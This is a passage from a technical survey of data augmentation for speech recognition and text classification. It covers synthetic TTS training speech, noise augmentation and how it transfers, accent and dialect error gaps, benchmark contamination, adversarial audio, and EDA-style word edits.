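| Synthetic tutoring | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| Real tutoring | 17.7% | 14.6% |

Synthetic stories produced about 30% of the improvement that real ones did, and adding them to real stories made no significant difference. Synthetic tutoring speech made the model much worse at stories, although real tutoring speech made it better. A developer who tested only on tutoring would have missed this decline. The comparison is uneven, however, because there were 168 hours of real tutoring speech and only 26 of synthetic.

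Goodarzi and colleagues also swapped the texts between the two sets of synthetic voices. Training on story sentences in the tutored children's voices gave a WER of 17.7% on real stories, while training on tutoring-session sentences in the storytellers' voices gave 24.5%. Matching the text therefore mattered more than matching the speakers, which fits the view of TTS as a remedy for domain shift.

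Language models can also write the text for synthetic speech. *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (2025) used this approach to adapt speech recognition to people with dysarthria. With speech from Parler-TTS, WER was 7.71% with 10% synthetic data and 7.57% with 50%. With OpenVoice, WER rose from 8.24% to 9.14% as the synthetic share grew from 10% to 100%. For endangered languages without additional text, *Frustratingly Easy Data Augmentation for Low-Resource ASR* (2025) builds new sentences from the small transcribed corpus and synthesises speech from them. Varying the sounds and sentence structures could help more than keeping the sentences meaningful.

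### Measuring the gap between synthetic and real speech

Researchers usually measure this gap by training a recogniser only on synthetic speech and calculating its WER on real speech. *Evaluating Speech Synthesis by Training Recognizers on Synthetic Speech* (2023) explains that the reverse, testing a recogniser on synthetic speech, is misleading. Synthetic speech varies less than real speech, so a recogniser can transcribe all of it correctly and still fail on real speech. Goodarzi's model trained on synthetic stories had a WER of 2.1% on cloned children's voices and 16.4% on real ones. Synthetic test sets can also flag false failures. *Synthetic Twins* (2026) cites earlier work in which 21% to 34% of the failures flagged by such sets did not occur with human speech.

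Two further studies measured the gap on much larger or more difficult material. *SYNT++* (Hu, Armandpour and colleagues, 2021) re-created 960 hours of audiobooks, and *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) re-created 54 hours of telephone calls to banks.

| Study | Test speech | WER, trained on real | WER, trained on synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Clean audiobooks | 4.8% | 32.4% |
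| Hu and colleagues, large model | Clean audiobooks | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| Hu and colleagues, large model | Harder audiobooks | 6.9% | 18.2% |
| Goodarzi and colleagues | Children's stories | 8.8% | 16.4% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Bank calls | 10.3% | 36.7% |

Most of these ratios agree with *Evaluating and reducing the distance between synthetic and real speech distributions* (2022), which reports that training on synthetic speech at least doubled the WER in earlier work. The exact figure depends on the recogniser as well as the synthesiser. In *On the Effect of Purely Synthetic Training Data*, Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2024) trained three kinds of recogniser on the same synthetic speech and found that they differed in their sensitivity to it.

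### What synthetic speech lacks

Hu's team divides the gap between synthetic and real speech into four parts. Some synthetic recordings are unlike anything a person would produce, such as those with structured noise or the wrong words. Some kinds of real speech appear too often in the synthetic set, some appear too rarely, and some, such as speech in a particular accent, never appear.

Rhythm is one source of the problem, because many synthesisers predict a single duration for each sound in a given context, whereas people vary the duration. The 2025 Common Voice study used synthesisers that draw each duration at random from a learned distribution. *On the Relevance of Phoneme Duration Variability of Synthesized Training Data* (2023) instead altered the predicted durations with a random walk to bring them closer to real ones.

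Synthetic speech is also too clean. *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes et al., 2026), another study of the bank calls, used a program that predicts how natural listeners would find a recording. The synthetic calls scored 4.36 and the real ones 2.08. Adding measured room echo lowered the synthetic score to 1.34 but made the recordings better for training. Training on all the real calls alone gave a WER of 8.68%. Adding clean synthetic speech left it almost unchanged at 8.74%, while adding synthetic speech with echo reduced it to 8.01%. The synthetic voices differed from one another more than the real callers' voices did, so a lack of speaker variety cannot explain why the clean speech did not help.

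### Mixing real and synthetic speech

*Training Neural Speech Recognition Systems with Synthetic Speech Augmentation* (2018), an early study on LibriSpeech, concluded that real and synthetic speech must be mixed in the right ratio. *SynthASR* (2021) controls the ratio by sampling real and synthetic recordings with different weights.

Labrak and colleagues replaced part of the real calls with synthetic ones that included echo, keeping the total amount of speech roughly constant. The WER was 8.68% with real calls alone, 8.85% with 20% synthetic speech, 8.45% with 30%, 9.31% with 50% and 10.26% with 90%. The 30% mixture did slightly better than real calls alone, but the 20% mixture did slightly worse, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The model's WER was 10.90% before any fine-tuning on bank calls, so even the 90% mixture improved it.

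Kumar and colleagues found a clearer case of harm. With one hour of real calls, increasing the synthetic speech from 1 hour to 25 hours cut the WER from 24.6% to 16.8%, but using all 54 hours raised it to 20.3%. They suggest that the extra synthetic speech outweighed the one real hour. Under the same training method, adding 54 hours of synthetic speech to 54 hours of real speech also raised the WER, from 10.8% to 12.6%.

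This contradicts the improvement to 8.01% in Labrak's study, although both studies used the same collection of calls and the same speech generator, and both added echo. Labrak's recogniser had already been trained on 38 hours of calls in several domains, while Kumar's was initially trained on audiobooks and had a WER of 66.4% on bank calls. Prior training on telephone speech may make a recogniser less likely to overfit to the quirks of synthetic speech, but the studies also used different language models and training methods.

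### Filtering and training differently

SYNT++ tries to correct the mixture by discarding recordings. A small network D estimates the probability that a recording and its text are real, based on how well a recogniser's output matches the text. The ratio

r = D / (1 − D)

then estimates how much more common such an example is in real data than in synthetic data. The program keeps the example with probability r/M, where M is the largest ratio found so far. If M is 4, it always keeps an example with D = 0.8, because r is also 4, and keeps one with D = 0.5 a quarter of the time. Filtering can remove artefacts and rebalance what the synthesiser produces, but it cannot add an accent the synthesiser never produces.

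The method's other component concerns batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that rescales signals by their average and spread. Hu and colleagues computed these statistics separately for real and synthetic speech and used only the real ones after training. On the harder LibriSpeech test, each component helped:

| Training data | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 9.5% | 6.9% |
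| Real and synthetic speech | 9.3% | 7.4% |
| With filtering | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| With separate statistics | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| With both | 8.5% | 6.5% |

Simply adding synthetic speech made the large model less accurate, while the full method made it slightly more accurate. New text helped far more when real data was limited. With 100 real hours, adding synthetic speech generated from the text of all 960 hours cut the WER from 20.9% to 13.2%, with or without SYNT++.

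Kumar and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to predict each next word of the correct transcript. They argue that, when the audio contains glitches, the model learns to continue fluently without support from the sound. Inserted words accounted for about two thirds of the errors after ordinary training on synthetic calls. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning. The model writes four transcripts of each recording, each transcript i gets a reward rᵢ = 1 − WER, and training favours those with a positive advantage:

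Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

This reduced the WER from 36.7% to 22.1%. Doing it after ordinary fine-tuning reduced the WER to 20.2%, still twice the error from training on real calls. *Task Arithmetic can Mitigate Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Su, Farn and colleagues, 2024) combines the weights of models trained separately on real and synthetic speech, which improved WER by an average of 10% on a set of spoken commands.

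### Synthetic accents compared with real ones

Klumpp, Chitkara and colleagues at Meta converted American audiobooks into seven other accents, with 53 hours for each, in *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023). Their converter takes the spoken text as characters, a label for the target accent, and acoustic features that preserve the original voice, rhythm and intonation. They trained one recogniser from scratch and fine-tuned another, HuBERT, which had been pretrained on audiobooks.

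| Recogniser and training data | Arabic | Hindi | Mandarin | European accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, audiobooks only | 24.7% | 23.5% | 33.9% | 37.9% |
| From scratch, with converted accents | 23.4% | 22.4% | 32.2% | 37.6% |
| HuBERT, audiobooks only | 26.9% | 26.9% | 34.2% | 43.4% |
| HuBERT, with converted accents | 29.4% | 28.0% | 37.3% | 43.1% |

The recogniser trained from scratch improved by about 5% in relative terms on the three accents included in its converted training speech. It hardly improved on the European accents, most of which were not included. The 5% may overstate the gain, because the converter was trained on those three accents using the same collection that supplied the test, which has four speakers per accent. HuBERT got worse on all three accents. Klumpp and colleagues suggest that it needed accented or synthetic speech in its pretraining data.

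*Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* compares synthetic accents directly with real ones. The researchers adapted a synthesiser to one speaker of each accent, using ten sentences that lasted about 36 seconds in total. A language model then edited the sounds, changing "will" to "vill" for Indian English, for example. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the output and tested it on real speech. These are averages over three speakers per accent:

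| Fine-tuning speech | Indian English | Korean English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Synthetic, adapted to the speaker | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| The same, with edited pronunciation | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| Real | 11.4% | 12.7% |

Synthetic accents brought 61% as much improvement as real recordings for Indian English and 71% as much for Korean English. Little of this gain came from accurate pronunciation. Replacing the same share of sounds at random worked almost as well as the language model's edits. For Indian English, even the sounds that annotators had heard in real accented speech usually beat random ones by less than a point. The recogniser seems to have gained mainly from learning to tolerate variation in pronunciation, much as it might gain from added noise.

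Whisper also made more errors on synthetic accents than on real ones. Its WER was 8.6% on real Indian English and 14.8% on the synthetic version. For Korean English, it was 14.1% on real speech, 33.8% on synthetic speech and 93.4% when sounds were substituted at random. *Accent Vector* also found that its synthetic accents raised Whisper's WER, which its authors expected because real accents do the same. But a higher WER is weak evidence that an accent is realistic if random substitutions raise it further.

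A converter usually needs accented recordings for training, but those are the data that are missing. *Prosodically Enhanced Foreign Accent Simulation by Discrete Token-based Resynthesis* (2025) avoids the problem by passing speech in one language through a model trained only on native speech in another, which imposes the second language's sounds and timing. *AccentCanvas* (2026), which presents a converter for dubbing films, found that training on synthetic speech alone produced English that was intelligible but lacked the intended foreign accent. Training on real recordings with a smaller amount of synthetic speech worked best.

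A few real recordings can be more useful than hundreds of synthetic ones. In the few-shot study, adding 500 synthetic sentences to three real ones lowered the WER for Indian English from 19.5% to 16.8% and made the result depend much less on which three the researchers picked. With about eight or more real sentences, training on those alone worked better than training on the mixture. For Korean English, the threshold was about 25.

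## How far acoustic augmentation carries over to accents, channels and domains it did not simulate

Training with added noise helps a speech recogniser cope with noise. If augmentation works largely as a regulariser, this training may plausibly also help with unfamiliar voices, codecs and accents, even though the added noise resembles none of them. However, most researchers test on the same kind of shift that they simulated.

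### Forty spoken-command models

Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, tested this on the simple task of recognising single words such as "yes" or "seven". They built 40 models from five kinds of neural network, with 20,000 to 37 million parameters. Each model learned from 25 hours of Google Speech Commands, which contains one-second recordings of 35 words. They then repeated the training with four kinds of altered audio: (1) SpecAugment's masks together with speed changes, (2) vehicle and motor noise, (3) gunshots and explosions, and (4) both kinds of noise combined. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from −5 to 25 dB.

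For the noisy tests, they mixed held-back commands at 5 dB with the training noises, with new recordings of similar sounds, or with noise from MUSAN. They also tested the models on the same words from two other collections: spoken digits from Texas Instruments, and digits, "yes" and "no" from Common Voice. These are the error rates of the best models:

| Test | Clean training | Noise training | Noise training with HuBERT features |
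|---|---|---|---|
| Clean commands | 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Commands in the training noises | 13.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Commands in new recordings of similar noise | 15.0% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Commands in MUSAN noise | 12.5% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Texas Instruments digits | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Common Voice | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |

Noise training carried over well to other noises. It removed 64% of the errors on speech in the training noises and 51% on speech in MUSAN noise, which was not used in training. But it nearly doubled the error on Common Voice, where the speakers and their microphones were new. The change on the Texas Instruments digits amounts to about four recordings out of 4,000.

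In the last column, the spectrogram is replaced with internal representations from a large version of HuBERT, a pretrained speech model, that was already fine-tuned for transcription. This lowered the Common Voice error to 2.0% but led to slightly more errors in noise than the spectrogram models made. Baranger and Maison list no matching result for HuBERT features without noise training, so pretraining may have either prevented the damage from noise training or outweighed it.

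### Why the robustness ratio is unreliable

To summarise all 40 models, Baranger and Maison use two measures. Let xᵢ be model i's accuracy on clean commands and yᵢ its accuracy on the shifted test, with a prime (′) for the same model after training on altered audio. Then

F = (1/N) Σᵢ [(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) + (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)]

R = (1/N) Σᵢ (dᵢ / d′ᵢ) − 1, where dᵢ = |xᵢ − yᵢ| / √2

F, for "fairness", adds up the changes in the two accuracies and has nothing to do with groups of people. R, for "robustness", measures how much the gap between the two accuracies has shrunk.

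| Training audio | F, training noises | F, MUSAN | F, Common Voice | R, training noises | R, MUSAN | R, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecAugment and speed | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Vehicles and motors | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 3.05 | 0.77 | 30.41 |
| Gunshots and explosions | 0.12 | −0.008 | −0.05 | 1.23 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Both noises | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 4.38 | 0.65 | 2.20 |

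With vehicle noise, the two accuracies together fell by an average of 6 points, as measured by F. The R of 30.41 looks like a very large gain in robustness to new speakers only because each model's ratio is divided by d′ᵢ, its gap after augmentation. A model whose gap shrinks from 6 points to 3 has a ratio of 2, but if the gap shrinks to 0.005 points, the ratio is 1,200. One such model among 40 would put R at about 30 even if the other 39 had not changed.

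R also gives more weight to improvement than to deterioration. If one model's gap halves and another's doubles, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and R is +0.25. A gap can also close because accuracy on clean speech has fallen. In Baranger and Maison's best results, noise training widened the difference between clean commands and Common Voice from 0.1 to 3.3 points, yet they interpret the positive R values on Common Voice as a sign of greater robustness. Dividing the average gap before noise training by the average gap afterwards would be much more stable.

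F is therefore the better guide here. On the noises used in training, masking with speed changes helped much less than noise training did, but on MUSAN noise, only training on vehicle and motor noise helped more than it did. Masking with speed changes was also the only augmentation without a negative F on the new speakers in Common Voice. As with image classifiers, models that did well on clean commands also tended to do well in noise, but this relation was weaker for new speakers.

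### Which corruptions prepare a model for which

Some noises are better preparation than others. Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Domain Shift in Spoken Language Identification*, fine-tuned a version of wav2vec 2.0 to tell whether a Common Voice recording was in French, Spanish, German or Mandarin. They used four conditions: clean speech, real background chatter, simulated wind and clipping, the distortion from an overloaded microphone. Every model learned from 4,500 utterances, either all in one condition or divided equally among three. They tested the models trained on three conditions on the fourth:

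| Training audio | Clean | Chatter | Wind | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.3% | 84.8% | 73.6% | 92.1% |
| Chatter | 90.3% | 87.4% | 61.1% | 85.4% |
| Wind | 93.4% | 82.6% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Clipping | 94.8% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 92.9% |
| The three other conditions | 93.7% | 81.8% | 75.2% | 92.3% |
| The same, with MMD | 95.1% | 81.9% | 71.7% | 94.6% |
| The same, with DANN | 94.8% | 83.1% | 74.3% | 93.6% |

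Transfer between noise types was asymmetric. A model trained on wind noise was 82.6% accurate in chatter, but one trained on chatter was only 61.1% accurate in wind. That is 12.5 points lower than a model trained on clean speech, so training on one type of noise can make a model less accurate in another.

Two methods that train a model to ignore the recording condition did not clearly beat ordinary training on the same mixture, which averaged 85.8%. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which penalises differences between the model's average internal representations of each condition, also averaged 85.8%. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) method, which trains the model to prevent a second network from guessing the condition, averaged 86.4%.

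Derrida and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on exposure to varied conditions and less on enforced invariance. Their small experiment supports the claim about invariance better than the claim about exposure. On chatter, wind and clipping, training on the three other conditions gave an average of 83.1%, compared with 83.5% for training on clean speech alone.

Exposure helped more in their larger experiment, with a system that distinguishes 126 languages. They fine-tuned it on clean speech, chatter and clipping, then tested it on everyday background noise and on LPC10, a codec that compresses speech very heavily. These are accuracies on FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in many languages:

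| Training audio | Everyday noise | LPC10 codec |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.5% | 61.8% |
| Chatter | 88.2% | 68.1% |
| Clean, chatter and clipping | 88.9% | 68.7% |
| The test condition itself | 89.4% | 92.2% |

Training on the mixture worked nearly as well as training on everyday noise itself, but closed less than a quarter of the gap for the codec. Training on chatter alone achieved almost all of the mixture's gain in both cases. Having one suitable noise in the training data evidently mattered more than the number of conditions.

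### Whisper's varied recordings

Whisper's developers relied on variety in real recordings. Compared with the wav2vec 2.0 model that matched it on clean audiobooks, Radford and colleagues report an average relative reduction of 55.2% on the thirteen other test sets. Some of the sets show how it varied:

| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech other | 6.2% | 5.2% | 16% |
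| Common Voice | 29.9% | 9.0% | 70% |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% | 61% |
| African American speakers (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% | 54% |
| AMI meetings, headset | 37.0% | 16.9% | 54% |
| AMI meetings, distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% | 46% |

Training on simulated rooms reduced errors on Google's first test device by 56%, but the simulation was designed for that kind of shift. Whisper improved on accents, telephone calls and meetings at the same time, though its error rate on the distant microphone was still more than twice its error rate on the headsets.

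The Whisper model in this comparison was trained with SpecAugment but without added noise or echo, yet it coped well with noise. Radford and colleagues mixed pub noise into LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 models trained on LibriSpeech. Many of those models were more accurate when the noise was faint (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB), but Whisper was more accurate than all of them below 10 dB.

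### Speech Robust Bench

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Robust Bench*, ran a broader comparison. Their benchmark has 114 alterations, including noise, echo, filters and changes of speed, along with real recordings of accents, meetings and dinner parties. For each condition, they subtract a recogniser's WER on clean speech from its WER in that condition. Before averaging, they divide the result by an estimate of how badly the condition damages the audio, so that failures on mildly altered speech count for more. Lower scores are better:

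| English recogniser | WER, clean | Noise | Echo and rooms | Accents | Distant microphones | Average of all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 8.0% | 3.1 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 40.9 | 13.0 |
| Parakeet (NVIDIA) | 5.9% | 4.2 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 48.3 | 15.0 |
| Canary (NVIDIA) | 6.0% | 4.4 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 45.7 | 17.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 37.3 | 60.6 | 77.3 | 42.4 |

At the time, Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, and Whisper was tenth. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) later described the ranking as covering 86 systems and 12 datasets. Shah and colleagues attribute Whisper's strength on echo and special effects to the variety of its training audio, which probably included film soundtracks and many kinds of rooms.

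The accent scores compare accented Common Voice sentences with LibriSpeech audiobooks, so they also include differences in text and microphone, but some score differences are too large for that to matter much. Canary had the lowest WER on clean Spanish, 3.2%, but its WER rose by 205 points on accented Spanish. Whisper's rise was about a hundredth as large on the adjusted scale.

Shah and colleagues also compared men and women, using the logarithm of the ratio between their error rates. On average, the recognisers did worse for women on LibriSpeech and Spanish audiobooks, and worse for men on TED talks, Common Voice and AMI meetings. A gender gap in one collection may therefore reflect who was recorded as much as how accurately the recogniser transcribes women's and men's voices in general.

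### More hours or more kinds of speech

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of labelled audio, compared with 960 for a model trained on all of LibriSpeech, and its audio came from far more sources. Its advantage therefore does not show whether variety or quantity matters more. Model size is a less likely explanation. The smallest Whisper has only 39 million parameters and a WER of 6.7% on clean audiobooks, but it roughly matched the best LibriSpeech model on the other test sets.

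Radford and colleagues also trained a medium-sized Whisper on random portions of its data and averaged its WER over twelve English test sets:

| Hours of training audio | Average WER, English |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

When trained on 3,405 hours of audio, Whisper was about as inaccurate as the LibriSpeech model had been on a similar group of tests. Varied sources were evidently not enough without a lot of audio, at least for a model without earlier pretraining. Increasing the audio more than twelvefold from 54,486 hours lowered the error rate by only one more point. But a random subset of the training data also contains fewer speakers and sources, so this experiment reduces variety along with quantity.

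Across all the recognisers in Speech Robust Bench, the number of training hours had only a minor influence on robustness, less than model size did. Even with 60,000 hours of pretraining audio, wav2vec 2.0 did badly on accents, which suggests that hours alone are a poor guide to robustness. The results do not show whether more varied audio helps, because Shah and colleagues did not measure variety separately.

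A better test would keep the hours of speech fixed and vary the kind. The Dutch experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close. Adding non-native speech left half as many errors on non-native speakers as adding slightly more native speech, so for an accent missing from the training data, the kind of speech added mattered more than the amount.

Covering more languages does not ensure coverage of accents either. Metzger and colleagues found that when speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, read one set of English sentences, Meta's MMS, designed to expand the number of languages a recogniser can handle, had a WER 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model. Across all cases where a later recogniser did worse than an earlier one on these sentences, WER rose by an average of 14.1 points for Nkore-accented English and 2.7 points for mainstream US English. Developers can easily miss such losses,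 because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the recognisers' technical reports used data chosen for its range of accents. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a collection of tests for African accents, likewise describes the standard English test sets as mostly North American and British.

### Accent and dialect gaps since 2020

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested five commercial recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans, matched by age and gender. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggested that it came from how the recognisers processed sound rather than vocabulary or grammar. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of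 samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2% from white speakers.

Error rates are now much lower, but large gaps remain. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, recorded 156 people with 14 English accents acting out calls to customer service, and tested twelve open models on the result. These are some of the WERs:

| Accent or dialect | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (Alibaba) | Whisper Large v3 | Average of 12 models |
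|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 4.7% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| General American | 5.0% | 9.9% | 7.1% |
| Southern US | 6.4% | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| African American Vernacular | 7.2% | 15.3% | 10.1% |
| Indian | 10.3% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| Scottish | 11.1% | 17.3% | 14.1% |
| Chinese | 10.3% | 20.1% | 14.6% |
| Singaporean | 10.9% | 18.0% | 14.8% |

Each of the twelve models made more than twice as many errors on its hardest accent as on its easiest. The error rate for African American Vernacular English was about 1.4 times that for General American, while in 2020 the rate for Black speakers was 1.8 times that for white speakers. The gap may have narrowed, but the 1.4 ratio comes from acted service calls, which are easier than the interviews used in 2020, and includes only ten speakers of the dialect.

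The way a program splits a long call can affect recognition accuracy more than the speaker's accent does. Whisper Large v3 had an average WER of 10.7% when people marked the start and end of each utterance, and 42.9% when the program cut the audio every 30 seconds. Qwen3-ASR had almost the same WER either way. None of the usual noise, echo or speed augmentations would prepare a recogniser for badly placed cuts.

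For varieties further from the training data, recognition can fail almost completely without fine-tuning. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, describes work by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois. Whisper Large had a WER of 89%, while a medium-sized Whisper fine-tuned on Patois reached 30%. Their whole collection has only 42.6 hours of speech. They also fitted a formula for the error in terms of model size M and amount of training data D:

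WER = 158.06 · M^(−0.255) · D^(−0.269)

By this formula, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.269) ≈ 13 times as much data or 2^(1/0.255) ≈ 15 times as large a model. TRIDENT presents this as a reason to favour more data, but the two exponents are so close that the better choice probably depends on the relative cost of recordings and computing. Radford and colleagues had found a similar rate across languages, with WER halving for every 16-fold increase in a language's training data.

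Many accents still have no such measurements. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) introduces recordings of 57 speakers because existing collections contain very little Nepali-accented English. Current open recognisers performed substantially worse on these recordings than they did in published LibriSpeech results.

### Private tests and memorised transcripts

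Public test sets can also make a recogniser look more robust than it is. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) silenced names and numbers in recordings from VoxPopuli, a public collection of European Parliament speeches. Some recognisers still transcribed the missing words. Some also reproduced mistakes in the official transcripts, but transcribed the same sentences correctly when a generic synthetic voice read them. Most of the eleven models they examined showed at least one sign of fitting to the benchmark.

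The training data of a model trained on web audio may include the test recordings, which affects comparisons between augmentation and web-scale data. Whisper's developers removed transcripts from the training data that overlapped with the test sets they considered most at risk, but they named only a collection of TED talks. Beck and colleagues recorded new calls partly to avoid this overlap.

Ayllon and colleagues therefore compared 40 recognisers on about 17 hours of private recordings. These are the ranges for the ten best:

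| Speech | WER, ten best recognisers |
|---|---|
| Native English accents | 4.4–7.0% |
| Second-language varieties, such as Indian and Nigerian English | 6.6–13.0% |
| Conversation | 6.5–8.8% |
| Speech over music | 2.6–4.0% |
| Speech in noise, such as traffic and crowds | 12.5–19.5% |

For the best systems, casual conversation was no longer much harder than native accented speech, although the weakest recogniser had a WER of 31.5% on casual conversation. Background noise remained the hardest of these conditions, even though it is among the easiest to simulate. The same ten recognisers also had error rates 3 to 5 points higher on excited or laughing speech than on angry or frightened speech. The researchers suspect that training data contains too little joyful speech, and adding noise or changing the speed would not supply it. The accent results use only ten clips per accent, so they are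 better for comparing broad groups than individual accents.

### Noise training and adversarial audio

If noise training produced robustness in general, it should also help against adversarial audio, in which an attacker designs the added sound to cause a particular error. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four recognisers on 100 hours of LibriSpeech without augmentation, with speed changes, and with speed changes, noise and echo. They then measured how often an attacker with full access to the model could make it output a chosen sentence:

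| Recogniser | No augmentation | Speed changes | Speed, noise and echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| First sequence-to-sequence model | 88.3% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Second sequence-to-sequence model | 98.3% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise training improves adversarial robustness, but the attack success rate fell clearly for only one of the four models. The full augmentation reduced the second sequence-to-sequence model's word error rate in ordinary noise from 21.1% to 14.4%, yet the attack still succeeded against that model 96% of the time.

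Speech Robust Bench gives further reason to treat robustness to adversarial attacks separately from robustness to ordinary noise and echo. Wav2vec 2.0 large was by far the least robust of three models to noise and echo, but attacks tailored to each English recording raised its WER the least, by 31 points, compared with 54 for Whisper large and 69 for Parakeet.

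## Editing words and characters in training text

Methods for altering training text differ mainly in how much information about the language guides each change. This table applies them to one favourable line from a film review, starting with the crudest:

| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| None | A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life. |
| Synonym replacement | A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life. |
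| Random insertion | A sad, superior human comedy played out on funniness the back roads of life. |
| Random swap | A sad, superior human comedy played out on roads back the of life. |
| Random deletion | A sad, superior human out on the roads of life. |
| Random punctuation | A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads; of life;. |
| Typing errors | A sad, supreior human comdy played out on the bavk roads of life. |
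| Language model, label ignored | A sad, pathetic human comedy played out on the back roads of life. |
| Language model, label given | A sad, brilliant human comedy played out on the back roads of life. |
| SSMBA | A sad, tender human story played out on the dusty roads of life. |

The four word edits come from *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019), and the punctuation example comes from *AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021). The last four rows are invented examples.

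### Random word edits and punctuation

Wei and Zou call their method Easy Data Augmentation (EDA). For each new copy of a sentence, the program picks one of four operations:

- Synonym replacement exchanges n words for synonyms from WordNet, an English dictionary database. It skips very common words such as "the".
- Random insertion places a synonym of some word in the sentence at a random position, n times.
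- Random swap exchanges the positions of two words, n times.
- Random deletion removes each word with probability p.

Longer sentences get more changes. For a sentence of l words,

n = αl and p = α

Wei and Zou recommend an α of 0.05 or 0.1, which means about one change in a 13-word sentence. The examples in the table are more heavily edited. They also show a weakness of dictionary synonyms, which are chosen without regard to the surrounding words. For example, "back roads" became "backward road".

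Karimi and colleagues leave every word in place and only insert punctuation. They randomly choose the positions and the number of marks, from one up to a third of the number of words. The marks are full stops, commas, colons, semicolons, question marks and exclamation marks.

Both teams averaged accuracy over five classification tasks, such as judging reviews and sorting questions by type. They used a recurrent network and a convolutional network, which detects short runs of informative words.

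| Training sentences | Wei and Zou, none → EDA | Karimi and colleagues, none → EDA | Karimi and colleagues, none → punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.9% → 79.9% | 75.0% → 76.8% | 75.0% → 78.2% |
| 2,000 | 84.6% → 85.4% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 83.2% → 84.2% |
| 5,000 | 86.9% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 84.9% | 86.5% → 86.9% |
| All | 87.8% → 88.6% | 87.9% → 86.3% | 87.9% → 88.4% |

Karimi and colleagues agree with Wei and Zou that EDA helps with 500 training sentences, but the two teams disagree about larger sets. One likely reason is that Karimi and colleagues made 16 copies of every sentence, whereas Wei and Zou recommend four for sets of 5,000 or more. The teams also split the data into training and test sets differently.

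Random punctuation adds no vocabulary and hardly resembles ordinary writing, yet it helped more than EDA. Deleting and swapping words also helped in Wei and Zou's tests, as long as the changes were few. These gains therefore look like regularisation. All the tests were in-distribution, so they don't show whether either method helps with a natural shift. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for pretrained models such as BERT, a Transformer trained to fill in missing words. When Karimi and colleagues added random punctuation to BERT's training text, accuracy in classifying questions by type rose by 0.2 percentage points, or one question in a test of 500.

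### Why one wrong letter matters

Typing errors are a shift that engineers can imitate directly. They disrupt a language model more than their size suggests because the model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, Srivastava and Chiang (2023) give an example from Swiss German. A German BERT splits the standard German word for "sunny", "sonnig", into "sonn" and "ig", but the Swiss German "sunnig" into "sun" and "nig", so the two words share no tokens even though they differ by only one letter.

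Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how many tokens character and word edits change, using five families of tokenisers, in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* At a noise rate of 10%, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The damage also depends on the kind of edit. When both kinds changed the same number of tokens, the word edits altered the model's internal representation about three times as much as the character edits did.

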